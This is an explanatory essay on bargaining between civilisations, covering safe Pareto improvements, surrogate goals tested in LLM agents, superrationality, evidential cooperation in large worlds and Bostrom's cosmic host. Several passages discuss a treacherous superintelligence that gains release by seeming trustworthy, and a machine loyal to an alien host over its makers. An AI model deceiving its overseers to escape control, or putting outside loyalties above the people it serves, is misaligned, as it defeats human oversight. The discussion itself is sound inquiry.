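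*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) gives two examples. One is a simulated conflict, in which the parties make the same demands they otherwise would but, if talks fail, honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. The other is a surrogate goal, a harmless extra goal that draws threats away from what a party really values. A civilisation that feared threats against its inhabited worlds could make its negotiators care just as much about an empty world. An aggressor could then threaten the empty world just as effectively, and nobody would die if it carried out the threat.

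A surrogate goal works only if the aggressor believes that the negotiators care about it. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested whether language models could react to threats to burn money exactly as they react to ordinary threats. Across 101 scenarios, simple instructions worked poorly. Further training worked much better, as did a three-step method in which the model detected a threat to burn money, translated it into an ordinary threat and answered that. That method had the fewest side effects. These results show that designers can build roughly the right behaviour into an agent, but not that a stranger would believe the agent had it.

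*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies programs that detect when their demands clash and then look for an outcome better for both. It shows that, under certain assumptions about players' beliefs, each player does at least as well if it is willing to fall back on an outcome that gives it the least it could get in any efficient outcome. In the star-system dispute that minimum is 40, so two clashing demands for 60 would leave each side with at least 40 instead of 20.

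Making a clash less destructive risks encouraging higher demands. If a clash yields 40 systems, demanding 60 is never worse than staying flexible and is often better. Both sides may then demand 60 and end up with 40 each, which is less than the 46.7 they expected when a clash meant war. As one remedy, DiGiovanni considers offering the fallback only to a party whose demands are the same as they would have been without it. To check this, a civilisation would have to know what an unfamiliar civilisation would have demanded without the fallback.

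The newest results are in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026). The parties agree what each result of a symbolic version of their dispute will make them do in the real one, and then play the symbolic version. Each result must be at least as good for everyone as its real counterpart and preserve the strategic structure, so that nobody has a reason to change their demands.

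Their theorems imply that two civilisations cannot improve the star-system dispute in this way through payments to each other alone. Every peaceful outcome already uses all 100 systems, so one side can gain there only if the other loses. Preserving the incentives then rules out improving the outcome of a clash as well.

A third civilisation could make both rivals better off. The rivals would agree that if their symbolic demands clash, they will keep the peace, take 20 systems each and give the other 60 to the third civilisation, which buys this claim in advance. If the buyer puts the chance of a clash at one in nine, the claim is worth about 6.7 systems. Splitting the payment equally raises each rival's expected payoff from 46.7 systems to 50 and gives neither a new reason to demand more. The buyer must have no influence over the dispute, and the rivals must trust each other to keep the agreement.

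Sauerberg and Oesterheld also tested their methods without outside buyers on 50,000 random games of each of seven sizes. Payments between the players made safe improvements much more common, but also tended to make it harder for the players to agree on which one to adopt. An earlier paper, *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025), studies commitments that others can verify only afterwards, which is closer to the position of civilisations light years apart. In some of the cases it covers, working out whether a safe improvement exists is computationally hard.

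### What to settle early and what to leave open

The insurance argument for committing early concerns what a civilisation promises to give, while the danger of commitment races comes from what it insists on getting. Two civilisations that each promise to leave the other at least a tenth can both keep their promises, but two that each insist on 60 per cent cannot both succeed. A civilisation can therefore commit early to a minimum for others and leave its own demands open until contact.

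An early demand has little effect on strangers. It can sway them only if they learn of it or predict it while they can still adapt. If they have already committed to a demand of their own, it only leads to war.

A civilisation that keeps its demands open can be exploited. DiGiovanni considers an agent that demands 60 per cent but will back down if it finds that the other side has made an incompatible commitment. Others who know this can demand more. The civilisation therefore needs some protection, such as a policy of random refusal. On Earth, parties could list their demands in a shared registry, where each demand would stay provisional for a fixed period so that they had time to notice a clash and withdraw. Separate civilisations have no such registry, and those expanding fast may have little time for a waiting period before they meet. They might do better to choose a procedure in advance,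 such as a lottery or a simulated war, and fill in the numbers at contact.

Some safeguards work only if they are adopted early. DiGiovanni notes that surrogate goals, for example, arguably have to be adopted before any other bargaining commitment. Strict rules can also block surrogate goals by accident. In one example, developers forbid an artificial intelligence to change its values without human approval, and a war then kills everyone who could have approved a surrogate goal. A civilisation could make the same mistake by forbidding its probes from ever revising their goals.

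Vague terms are useful where honest parties might disagree. If the two civilisations five systems apart had committed only to a "fair" division, they could probably have settled somewhere in between. But a promise to leave a weaker neighbour "a fair share" would let the victor decide that a thousandth was fair. A civilisation should therefore be precise about the least it will leave to others and about not striking first, and leave open how to divide the rest. It should also be slow to commit to automatic punishment, because an apparent breach may only reflect a different reading of the same rule.

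## How this differs from acausal trade

A civilisation that promises to leave weaker neighbours a tenth of the resources expects to meet them, whereas partners in acausal trade expect never to interact, even by signal. Writers often discuss advance commitment and acausal trade together because both require strangers to make choices without talking first. But the arguments for them depend on different assumptions, so a civilisation that rejects the idea of acausal trade may still have good reason to bind itself before contact.

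### Superrationality

*Dilemmas for Superrational Thinkers, Leading Up to a Luring Lottery* (Hofstadter, 1985), first published as a magazine column in June 1983, discusses games in which people must choose without consulting each other. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had tried one on twenty friends and colleagues. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) gives a simplified version in which twenty people receive the same letter and must each reply with C or D. Replying C gives each of the other 19 players $2, while replying D gives the person replying $5. According to the letter, the organiser chose people who think alike about odd problems of this kind.

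A player gets $5 more by replying D, whatever the others do. But each player gets only $5 if everyone replies D, compared with $38 if everyone replies C. A causal decision theorist replies D, because one player's reply has no effect on anyone else's.

Now suppose the other 19 are exact copies of the first player, reading the same letter in the same surroundings. They will give the same reply she does, so she is effectively choosing between $38 and $5. Oesterheld argues that the case for C weakens only gradually as the copies become less exact. C is worthwhile if choosing it raises the expected number of other players who choose C by more than 2.5, or about 13 percentage points in the probability that each of the 19 does so.

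Hofstadter called this kind of reasoning superrationality. He compared it to a child dividing 507 by 13, who works out the answer rather than choosing it. If good reasoning leads one player to cooperate, it should lead every player who reasons well to cooperate. Most of his friends were not persuaded. Fourteen defected, and some of the six who cooperated had other reasons. One had flipped a coin, and another did not want an international journal to record him as a defector.

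### Cooperation across a large universe

Oesterheld thinks superrationality matters little between people on Earth, who are relatively few and can usually reward or punish each other. He applies it to the universe as a whole. The universe is probably far larger than the part anyone can observe and may be infinite, so some civilisations far beyond any possible contact with us should contain people who reason about such problems much as we do. Oesterheld originally called this argument multiverse-wide superrationality, but it is now usually called evidential cooperation in large worlds, or ECL. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which did some of the early work, does not currently count ECL among its research priorities, according to its *Overview*.

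Suppose someone cares only about reducing suffering and lives in a world where little suffering remains. She can either reduce it slightly further, which is worth 1 to people who share her values, or create a thriving society of artists and scientists, which is worth 100 to people elsewhere who value such things. In another region, an art lover lives in a world full of both art and misery, and could relieve the misery with little loss of art. If the two reason alike, her decision to help is evidence that the art lover will help too.

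A decision-maker's link to any one distant agent can be weak. If her decision makes each of a billion agents one percentage point more likely to cooperate, she can expect ten million more of them to cooperate.

Acausal trade in the narrow sense does not require the agents to be similar. Each has a detailed model of the other, such as its source code, and cooperates only if it can predict from the model that the other will cooperate too. This could lead to an endless loop of models within models, which agents can sometimes escape with proofs like FairBot's. Oesterheld regards superrationality as a special case in which similarity makes the modelling unnecessary. If so, humans could use superrationality, whereas most discussion of acausal trade concerns superintelligent machines.

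Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, doubts that there is a principled distinction between this and acausal trade. An agent cannot first work out what its choice would reveal about other agents and then choose, because they are trying to work out the same thing about it.

### The same inequality with different causes

Suppose helping another civilisation costs 1 and being helped is worth 10. Let Δ be the difference that helping makes to the chance of being helped:

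Δ = P(being helped, if one helps) − P(being helped, if one does not)

Helping is worthwhile when 10Δ > 1, or Δ > 0.1. Oesterheld derives the general rule that the benefit must exceed the loss from helping divided by Δ. If each of two agents is 80 per cent likely to do whatever the other does, Δ is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so cooperation is worthwhile if the benefit is more than five thirds of the loss.

Civilisations that expect to meet can raise Δ in many ordinary ways. A stranger might inspect the other side's norm, learn of its past conduct or fear its allies. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance of meeting someone stronger, and a record of helping others raises the chance of good treatment at that meeting from 20 to 70 per cent. Then Δ is 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.15, and helping is worthwhile. This works even if the two minds are nothing alike and the stranger thinks superrationality is absurd.

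If the civilisations will never meet, no one can inspect a norm, remember a kindness or punish a betrayal. In that case, only a correlation between the agents' reasoning can raise Δ.

The huge number of distant agents strengthens the case for helping less than one might expect, because an agent's decision to help is also evidence that distant agents who share her values will make the same sacrifice, which is a further loss by her own standards. Treutlein gives an example with two equally common sets of values, where each player can produce either 2 units for both sets, or 3 units for her own and nothing for the other.

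With one other player, cooperation is never worthwhile, even if everyone decides alike. The helper gives up 1 unit of what she values, and loses another half a unit on average because the other player may share her values and give up a unit too. Her expected gain from the chance that the other player has different values is at most 1 unit. With ten other players, her expected loss is 6 units and her expected gain is at most 10, so cooperation can be worthwhile. On these figures, it takes at least three other players.

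In a very large universe, the helper's own sacrifice is negligible beside those of everyone who decides as she does. With the earlier cost of 1 and benefit of 10, and two sets of values, helping is worthwhile if all these agents decide alike and more than one in eleven of them holds the other set of values. But her decision may reveal less about people whose values differ from hers. If it is only a tenth as informative about them, they must make up more than half of the total, so the whole argument can depend on a guess about how informative her decision is. *Implications of ECL*, an online essay, considers two groups of altruists on Earth, one focused on creating good futures and the other on preventing bad ones. Its author guesses that his decisions are at least a tenth as much evidence about people who do not share his values as about those who do, but he is quite uncertain.

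Treutlein also asks which outcomes could be stable. He uses the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's idea of a dependency equilibrium, which is a shared belief about how everyone's choices go together, under which each player's action is the best available given what it reveals about the others. Treutlein proves that an outcome can be such an equilibrium if everyone does at least as well as they would if nobody took account of anyone else's choices. But if the players' choices are independent, only the ordinary equilibria remain. In the simplest case, everyone then pursues their own values in their own part of the universe.

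Like Tennenholtz's result for programs, this leaves the terms of cooperation open. Treutlein suggests that distant agents might all settle on the Nash bargaining solution, because it follows from a few plausible principles. He also shows that some of them could sometimes do better by leaving that bargain and cooperating only with each other. Agents that cannot communicate would then have to guess which group they belonged to.

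### What the decision theories recommend

Updateless decision theory is the view that one should follow the policy that would have looked best before learning one's own situation. In a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging, a highly reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor pays $10,000, but only to people who would have handed over the $100 after tails. Before the toss, being willing to pay is worth $4,950 on average. After tails, an updateless agent pays, while causal and evidential decision theorists keep their money unless they have already bound themselves to pay.

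A civilisation that has just discovered that it is the stronger one is like the player in counterfactual mugging who sees the coin land tails. It would have wanted the norm before it found out, but now it can only lose by following it.

| Situation | Causal | Evidential | Updateless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact lies ahead, and strangers may be able to check one's norm | Commit if this will improve their conduct enough | Commit, counting similarity of reasoning as well | Follow the norm if it is the best policy |
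| Contact has come, and one is stronger and free to do anything | Take everything | Take everything, unless this is bad news about someone still to be met | Keep the norm if it looked best beforehand |
| No contact will ever happen, but similar agents exist far away | Give nothing | Help if the correlation is strong enough | Help on the same condition |
| No contact will ever happen, and one already knows what the others chose | Give nothing | Give nothing | Help if that policy looked best before one knew |

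Learning what others will do can destroy evidential cooperation. In one of Oesterheld's examples, a postal worker who predicts replies almost perfectly tells a player that 18 of the other 19 will defect. Her own reply now gives her almost no further evidence about theirs, so she defects too. The postal worker gives the other players similar news, and they defect for the same reason. *Implications of ECL* warns that a civilisation using evidential decision theory could therefore lose influence by learning too much too early.

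A causal decision theorist can achieve some of the cooperation that superrationality recommends by committing in advance. If she knows that someone will copy her tonight and make the copies play the game tomorrow, she should commit to cooperating today, because this will cause the copies to cooperate. But nothing she does now can change how distant strangers who already exist have reasoned. Oesterheld accepts that such a precommitment does not lead to full cooperation across the universe.

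Before contact, by contrast, adopting a norm can still cause other civilisations to behave better when they arrive. A causal decision theorist can endorse an advance commitment for that reason alone, if she has some way to ensure she keeps it.

### What each argument depends on

An advance commitment is useful only if the civilisation that makes it meets another. Cook's pessimistic result, that our descendants will probably never reach a grabby civilisation, therefore weakens the case for committing considerably. It does not weaken the case for evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), which relies on civilisations beyond our reach.

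ECL requires more of those civilisations. Some of them must reason as the helper does, care about places they will never see, and have values that she can guess and promote. Everyone must also stand to gain from the exchange. An infinite universe would contain plenty of suitable partners, but would also make it unclear how to add up the benefits. Treutlein avoids this problem by assuming a finite number of agents.

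The two arguments also support protecting different values. Under a norm for contact, the easiest neighbour to satisfy is one that wants only to run its own planet in peace. Since that neighbour does not care what happens anywhere else, no one can use ECL to benefit it from afar. ECL also gives no reason to help those who do not reason superrationally. Oesterheld notes that this leaves out young children, animals and philosophers who would defect against their own copies, though he cares about all of them for other reasons.

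ECL can include people whom a norm of reasonable values would exclude. Oesterheld imagines twenty sadists playing a donation game in which the payoffs are hours to spend torturing someone. If they reason superrationally, they cooperate, because each of them then gets more hours. If enough sadists across the universe reasoned like this, their wishes would have some weight in the compromise, although other cooperators' horror at those wishes would count against them. A civilisation preparing for contact can refuse to promote such values.

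The two arguments also differ in what evidence could count against them. If a civilisation keeps its norm and the first strangers it meets ignore it, the civilisation learns that its commitment did not work, perhaps after suffering serious harm. No observation could reveal a comparable failure in ECL, because the partners are too far away to see. Oesterheld concedes that superrationality cannot be tested even between people in the same room. If two copies both cooperate, a causal decision theorist will say that the second would have cooperated anyway, so the first should have defected. Observation cannot settle this disagreement, because it is about what would have happened if the first had defected.

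Psychologists can still test whether people reason this way. In experiments that Oesterheld cites, 97 per cent of participants defected in a prisoner's dilemma when told the other player had defected, and 84 per cent when told the other had cooperated. When told nothing, only 63 per cent defected. This fits superrationality, because a player's own choice is better evidence about the other player when the other's choice is unknown. But the standard explanation is that the participants were irrational, and Oesterheld doubts that people have strong superrational intuitions in everyday life.

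Nobody can punish cheating in ECL, because nobody can detect it. Oesterheld argues that cheaters still lose out. An agent that only tries to look cooperative has evidence that similar agents elsewhere are doing the same, and it loses the help they would have given. He imagines a player called Dennis who decides that the rational policy is "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". Other players have no reason to adopt that policy, and if they reason as Dennis does, each will make an exception for herself.

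This reply is convincing only if the correlation extends to how agents respond to the temptation to cheat. Two agents might both accept the argument for cooperation but differ in how well they resist a tempting exception. Cheats face the opposite incentives at contact, where they can gain a lot by pretending to follow a norm, but others have some chance of finding out and responding.

### The Demiurge's Older Brother

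Scott Alexander's story *The Demiurge's Older Brother* combines both kinds of argument. A machine called 9-tsiak reasons that it is almost certainly not the first superintelligence, and that any older one would have an overwhelming lead. So it builds a model of the rival it most fears, which calls itself Older Brother, and negotiates with the model.

9-tsiak begins with a threat to develop weapons that would make whole regions of space useless, a version of the scorched-earth strategy. Such a threat depends on contact because it can harm only a rival with a stake in the same space.

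Older Brother replies that it too woke up expecting to be the weaker one. It proposes that whichever machine turns out stronger should protect the other's values, as long as this is not too inconvenient. The two might average their values, or the stronger might leave the weaker alone in its own star system. This is the insurance model again, which needs only uncertainty about rank, a later meeting and some link between the two machines' choices. It also has little appeal for a machine with linear values, as one reader of the story objected.

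9-tsiak relies on correlated reasoning, assuming that every reasonable superintelligence will make the same commitment. The machines would not need this assumption if they could inspect each other when they met.

The simulated negotiation requires much more, because the real Older Brother takes no part in it and is bound by the terms only if it reasoned in much the same way and reached the same ones. 9-tsiak knows almost nothing about its rival except that it is older, so its model of the rival may reflect little beyond its own expectations. A civilisation that expects contact could use a similar exercise for the more modest purpose of guessing which norms a stranger would accept, and it could correct some of its mistakes when the stranger arrived.

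Older Brother then asks 9-tsiak to spare the biological species that would one day build Older Brother, even though Older Brother does not exist yet and might never. 9-tsiak objects that "nonexistent beings hold no leverage". Older Brother answers that if it does come to exist, it will destroy any machine that has not promised to do this.

9-tsiak notices that the threat would be pointless by then. Older Brother's makers would already have survived long enough to build it, so it would gain nothing by fighting. Older Brother appeals to Parfit's hitchhiker and says it will act as if its choices could determine whether it ever exists. To find this threat credible, 9-tsiak must believe that Older Brother applies updateless reasoning to its own existence and would fight a war on that basis, even with nothing to gain. A reader of the story pointed out that any machine considering the matter already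 exists, as do all the rivals that could harm it. Such a machine might do best to make peace with those rivals and conquer every species that has not yet built a machine of its own.

Young species can get similar protection without relying on beings that may never exist. If powerful civilisations have committed to treating others according to their records, a machine that might meet one of them has an ordinary selfish reason to spare a young species, whatever that species would have built.

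Older Brother's last demand is complete isolation. 9-tsiak must send no signals or probes to any system where intelligent life exists or might arise, and must disguise any engineering nearby. In the story, this prevents outside influence from changing the values that a future machine will inherit. Anyone who gives no weight to machines that do not exist can still favour strict non-interference, but only for the usual reasons.

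### Why such agents might give nothing

Some people hope that a superintelligent machine would leave humanity a few stars because agents using updateless or related decision theories cooperate with each other. A well-known objection is that these agents cooperate only when it gets them more of what they want.

Newcomb's problem illustrates the objection. A player can take only a closed box, or both it and an open box containing $1,000. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that the player would leave the $1,000, and nothing otherwise. Leaving the $1,000 is worthwhile if doing so raises the chance of finding the million by more than a tenth of a percentage point, so the predictor only has to be right more than 50.05 per cent of the time. But if the predictor fills the closed box regardless of its prediction, an updateless player takes both boxes. Similarly,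 the player would normally defect in a prisoner's dilemma against a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it.

A helpless civilisation may be in much the same position as the rock. For example, humans might be deciding whether to release a powerful machine that offers them half the universe in return. If they barely understand it and release it because they think it has an even chance of keeping its word, a treacherous machine gets out as easily as an honest one and keeps the whole universe instead of half. The machine has a reason to keep its promise only if the humans could have told whether it would, and humans who understood machines that well could probably build a trustworthy one instead.

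This objection also applies to contact. Like PrudentBot, even an updateless civilisation may exploit a weaker one that shows restraint unconditionally, unless its own policy affects how someone else acts, such as a third party or a stronger civilisation it has yet to meet.

Defenders of the hope reply that civilisations could insure one another before they know which of them will survive. Suppose that many civilisations are each about to build machines that may destroy them. Each intends, if it survives, to spend a millionth of its resources on whatever victorious machines elsewhere want, provided that those machines spare their makers. If only one civilisation in a thousand survives, and the difficulty of dealing at such a distance reduces what the machines receive by another factor of a thousand, each defeated civilisation could still expect about a trillionth of its universe. In a region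 as large as the part of the universe we can affect, that is about two billion stars if each galaxy has as many stars as the Milky Way.

Critics doubt that competent civilisations would join, just as healthy people do not want to share cancer insurance with a lifelong smoker who already has a large tumour. Defenders answer that the smoker could have joined at age ten, and that no civilisation yet knows whether it will be one of the lucky ones. But how a civilisation judges the offer may reveal its competence. If the scheme appeals only to those who don't think about it carefully, a competent civilisation has reason to be suspicious and may find better uses for the resources it can set aside for insurance.

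Almost all the scheme's members might also fail together, if building safe machines is too hard for civilisations like ours. Defenders think at least one in a thousand would probably survive even then. The remaining disagreement is largely about how much the scheme would help. The main critic accepts that it might do some good, but expects other motives for rescuing the victims, including kindness, to matter far more.

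This scheme differs from the insurance model for contact because the civilisations that pay never meet the victims or the machines. They have to work out from a distance which machines exist, what they want and whether they would keep the bargain. When two civilisations meet, the stronger can see whom it is sparing and does not have to pay anyone else to spare them.

### Acausal normalcy

Bargaining with imagined partners one at a time may be a poor way to cooperate. Acausal normalcy is the alternative view that civilisations should look for norms that thoughtful beings everywhere could endorse, much as moral philosophers already do. Civilisations can reason about each other through general arguments, which take far less computation than simulating particular aliens.

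This can seem circular, because each civilisation's support for a norm depends on the others' support. Payor's lemma, a result in logic, shows how such conditional support can still lead everyone to follow the norm. Let x be the statement that everyone follows the norm. Suppose it is provable that everyone will follow the norm if they can prove that "if x is provable, then x is true". The lemma then implies that x is provable.

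1. If x is true, then "if x is provable, then x is true" must also be true. So anyone who can prove x can prove this conditional as well.
2. By the supposition, everyone follows the norm if the conditional is provable. So if x is provable, x is true.
3. Steps 1 and 2 together prove the conditional. By the supposition, everyone therefore follows the norm.

The lemma applies equally to a foolish norm, provided everyone is disposed to follow it on those terms. It shows that civilisations could settle on a norm without simulating each other, but not which norm they would choose.

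The leading candidate is respect for boundaries, which means not crossing one without the consent of those inside. Cells have membranes, animals have skins, and people put up fences and draw borders. Almost anything that lasts long enough to think about norms has some boundary to protect, so it has a reason to support this norm that it doesn't have for, say, a norm of copying each season's fashions. The norm would require visitors from other civilisations to get some form of consent before coming to Earth.

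Fasan's metalaw gave every species a similar right to its own living space, and a civilisation that fears meeting a stronger one could adopt much the same rule to protect itself. Advance commitment and acausal normalcy may therefore recommend similar conduct. This agreement is encouraging but weak evidence, since humans worked out both sets of norms and may have read their own morality into them. Bostrom goes further than either with his idea of a cosmic host whose preferences newcomers might have reason to respect.

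Believing in such norms does not guarantee safety. Humans have a strong sense of boundaries and still invade each other's countries. Proponents of acausal normalcy do not expect machines to discover these norms and obey them automatically. A civilisation that knew it had no equal anywhere would have little selfish reason to care what others endorsed, although it could rarely be sure of that.

### When contact is likely but the choice comes first

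Two civilisations that expect to meet may have to choose their norms before either can learn what the other chose. Their decisions then resemble the replies in Hofstadter's game, except that the civilisations will meet afterwards and may be able to check each other's choices.

Oesterheld imagines the leader of a civilisation that has just found a much more primitive one. The primitive civilisation cannot retaliate, and her advisers want to destroy it and take its resources. Most civilisations hide, so she does not know how strong her own is compared with the others. Oesterheld argues that she should spare the primitive civilisation if her decision correlates strongly enough with those of other civilisations. The benefit would come from stronger civilisations that reason as she does and may one day find hers, so the primitive one need not be able to repay her.

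Oesterheld models this as a ladder. Each player can give $5 to the next player down or take $2 for herself, and nobody knows her own position. A player who gives has evidence that the player above her gives too, so she can expect about $5 instead of $2. If the players learn their positions, the player at the top sees that nobody can give her anything, and she takes the $2. The second player foresees this and does the same, and the same reasoning can lead every player below them to stop giving. Updateless players would keep giving, because they would still follow the policy that looked best before they learned their positions. He suggests that civilisations might hide partly to keep everyone ignorant of who is strongest.

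Before contact, inspection and similarity can both contribute to Δ. In the insurance model at even odds, the norm that leaves the weaker side a tenth was worth adopting only if doing so raised the other side's chance of adopting it by at least 16 percentage points. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the stranger will be able to read the civilisation's norm at contact and will match it. A causal decision theorist counts only those 10 points and refuses. Suppose also that in the remaining 90 per cent of cases, the civilisation's adopting the norm is evidence that the stranger is 8 points more likely to adopt it. An evidential decision theorist adds 0.9 × 8 to the 10, gets about 17 points and accepts.

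For a norm that leaves the weaker side only a hundredth, the required rise is 5 points, and the chance of inspection is enough by itself. A civilisation that cannot decide between the decision theories could therefore make a hundredth its firm minimum and treat anything above that as a bet on similar reasoning. The bet could succeed only if the civilisation made it before light from the neighbour revealed which norm the neighbour had adopted. After that, an evidential decision theorist would have nothing to gain from the similarity between the two civilisations, but the prospect of inspection would still be a reason to keep the minimum.

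## Deferring to norms that older civilisations may already hold

A civilisation that resolves to leave its neighbours a tenth of all resources has made up that rule itself. It could instead assume that older civilisations settled such questions long ago, and prepare to follow whatever they decided. Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, makes the fullest case for doing so. The paper is a draft about how humanity should build superintelligent machines, but much of its reasoning applies to any young civilisation that is about to become powerful. It has four steps:

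1. A "cosmic host" probably exists. This is Bostrom's term for the entity or entities whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale.
2. The host may support norms, much as human groups do at every scale from social clubs to the Geneva Conventions.
3. Newcomers would have both prudential and moral reasons to respect those norms.
4. Humanity should therefore design any superintelligence it builds to be a "good cosmic citizen", which respects the host's norms as its power grows.

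Bostrom says "probably" about the host but only "may" about its norms, so the conclusion can be no more certain than the claim about norms. He thinks a low probability could be enough. An earlier draft, *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics* (Bostrom, 2022), argues that cosmic cooperation deserves some investment if it has even a small chance of working.

### A host that exists may still be out of reach

Bostrom offers several independent reasons to believe in a host. The universe may be infinite, in which case it contains infinitely many advanced civilisations. Some physical theories imply many other universes. We may be living in a computer simulation, which would need at least one simulator. A god would also count, as would a superintelligence that humans build later.

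These reasons are much better support for thinking that a host exists than for thinking that we will meet one. Bostrom himself thinks it arguably unlikely that the observable universe contains other civilisations. In an infinite universe they are guaranteed to exist somewhere, but nearly all of them are too far away for their descendants ever to meet ours. The host can still matter to a newcomer in several ways, most of which need no contact between civilisations.

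| How the host could come to matter | What has to be true | Does it need a later meeting? |
|---|---|---|
| An older civilisation reaches ours | One exists in the region our descendants can affect | Yes |
| Our own superintelligence joins the host | We build one and it adopts the host's norms | Only with our own machine |
| Simulators alter our world or decide what follows it | We live in a simulation | No, because they already have access |
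| Distant civilisations respond to conduct they can only predict | They can model us, and we care what they do elsewhere | No |
| A god intervenes or judges us | Some religious view is true | No |

The fourth row is close to acausal trade. A host that cannot reach a region can still base its actions in the regions it controls on how it expects distant agents to behave. If those agents care about the regions the host controls, they have a reason to behave as it would like. The incentive can also be indirect, since one member of the host might want humans to act in a certain way only because another member is modelling humans and will treat the first member based on what it predicts humans will do.

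Simulators and gods might be able to control us but choose not to. Bostrom compares them to parents who hope their child will take over the family farm. The parents could guarantee this by injecting the child with a serum, but they refrain out of respect for the child's autonomy.

Only the first row gives the same reason for restraint as an advance commitment does. Someone who doubts the reasons in the other four should judge the prudential case for deference by the chance of contact alone, and an infinite universe does not raise that chance. Accepting them gives a reason to defer even if no aliens live within reach, but makes it much harder to say what deference requires. An expanding neighbour presumably wants others to respect its borders, while a simulator might want anything, including for us to behave as if it did not exist.

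### How norms could come to be shared

Advanced civilisations might come to want the same things. Bostrom mentions the old idea that sufficiently enlightened minds reach the same values. He also suggests that only a few ways of life may be stable for societies that have artificial advisers and can redesign themselves. He thinks the failure of human societies to converge so far is weak evidence against convergence, because their technology is about to change so much. A darker possibility is that most civilisations lose control of their machines, and nearly all of those machines end up with the same goal.

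Civilisations that want different things could still coordinate. Those that meet could develop norms as people do, and those that never meet could base their choices on predictions about each other. Even enemies may favour a common rule, just as two countries at war might both wish that somebody strong enough would arrive and make them stop. In the earlier draft, Bostrom adds that a civilisation might simply dislike disapproval. It can know that others condemn a type of act even if they never learn that it committed one.

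He also defines a society's moral norms there as the rules its members would enforce if they corrected their plain factual errors and inconsistencies. Human beings gain little by idealising much further, because nobody can tell what people would approve of after a million years of reflection. A host with superintelligence and plenty of time may have done that reflecting, and its members' conduct could then match their ideals far more closely than human conduct does.

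### The reasons for deference

The prudential reason is that the host may be able to affect us, or things we care about, and may care how we act. Bostrom adds that, as in the insurance argument, some prudential reasons depend on uncertainty, and a later, better-informed humanity may no longer be uncertain. Leaving every decision to our wiser descendants is therefore risky, since they might learn that they have nothing to fear.

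He gives three possible moral grounds for deference, which he calls constitutive, derivative and epistemic.

On the constitutive ground, cosmic norms, or an idealised version of them, are part of what morality is. *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics* describes norms as nested. A family's norms sit within those of its civilisation, which sit within those of the host, and a higher norm can show that a lower one is mistaken. This makes morality depend partly on power, because powerful actors have more say in which norms form. Bostrom asks whether his view comes too close to saying that the weak must suffer whatever the strong choose to do. He answers that norms protecting the weak can arise, for instance when one faction of an elite seeks popular support against another. He also suggests that our word "wrong" may have a fixed reference. In that case, a society's adopting the norm "might makes right" would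 not make cruelty right in our sense. But this second answer also weakens the constitutive ground, because if human usage fixes what "wrong" refers to, the host's norms cannot settle what is wrong in our sense unless our word already referred to the highest norms.

The derivative ground relies on ordinary duties of courtesy and cooperation. If everyone else in a sleeping compartment wants the window open, a strong passenger should not force it shut. Guests should follow the rules of the house, and immigrants should obey even mildly harmful laws that they could break undetected. But in each case, someone has entered a space that others already share. Humanity evolved where it lives, so an older civilisation that arrived here would be the guest and, on this reasoning, should follow our rules. The duty to defer is more plausible for a civilisation that expands into regions where others have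 long been settled.

According to the epistemic ground for deference, morality does not depend on what anyone agrees, but the host is more likely than humanity to have discovered it. Bostrom sees no reason why one species with a troubled history should be a better judge of moral truth than the average member of the host. This argument is stronger the more independently the members judge. Suppose 101 civilisations each have a 60 per cent chance of answering a moral question correctly. If their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time, but if they all make the same errors because the same pressures shaped them, it will be right only 60 per cent of the time. Civilisations may also come to dominate at the largest scale more because they are good at expanding than because they have moral insight.

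### What a good cosmic citizen does

Bostrom models the good cosmic citizen on a well-raised child. It cooperates widely, contributes to the common good and does not push its own aims too hard. The norms may let it use part of its resources for its own purposes. If members of the host are in conflict, it might mediate, though he warns that clumsy mediation can do harm. He recommends humility in method as well as conduct, and remarks that "Game theory may be morally suspect."

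The host may care more about the machine's character than about its exact goals. Bostrom expects the host to prefer newcomers that cooperate and whose values are resource-satiable, as human values appear to be.

Bostrom also argues that the host may want humanity to build superintelligence, because a machine that understood cosmic norms could uphold them in a region the host cannot reach. The host would then dislike delays that make it much more likely that nobody ever builds one. A leading developer's six-month pause to check its safety measures would worry it less than a worldwide moratorium that might become permanent. Bostrom finds it unclear whether building the machine sooner would give it a better or worse character. This part of the argument also assumes that the host would rather have a superintelligence here than none. He tries to support this assumption by noting that a machine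 fully loyal to the host would shut itself down if the host preferred that, though this would reassure the host more than it would the machine's makers.

### Finding out what the norms require

Nobody has heard from the host, so a newcomer has to guess its norms. Bostrom guesses that we should avoid harming things the host probably cares about, support cooperation that benefits everyone, and be modest and willing to learn. He also proposes securing resources and later letting cosmic norms govern their use.

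These guesses carry different risks. Let m be the chance that a guess is right, G the gain from following it if it is right, and L the loss if it is wrong. The guess is worth following when m is greater than L/(G + L). If a civilisation refrains from wrecking inhabited planets, it loses so little that even a small m is enough. If it gathers the resources of a thousand galaxies on the host's behalf, it could lose a great deal, because the host might have wanted those galaxies left alone.

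An essay from early 2026, *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*, offers a more systematic way of guessing. It starts from a game like those Thomas Schelling studied. Two people must meet in Paris during the day tomorrow without communicating, and both know this. Most people would go to the Eiffel Tower at noon. If ten strangers have to join them, the choice feels safer, because the most popular answer in a large group is easier to predict than one person's choice. That confidence makes more people willing to take part, which makes everyone more confident.

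The essay then moves from choosing a meeting place to choosing a moral verdict. In its thought experiment, members of every kind of successful civilisation separately say whether lying is good or bad, each knowing that everyone is trying to give the most common answer. A behaviour is "Schelling-good" if the most common answer would be "good". The respondents share no history, so they can rely only on what any lasting civilisation would know, such as which habits help societies survive and grow. The essay does not claim that Schelling-good behaviour is actually good, or that any particular alien civilisation exists.

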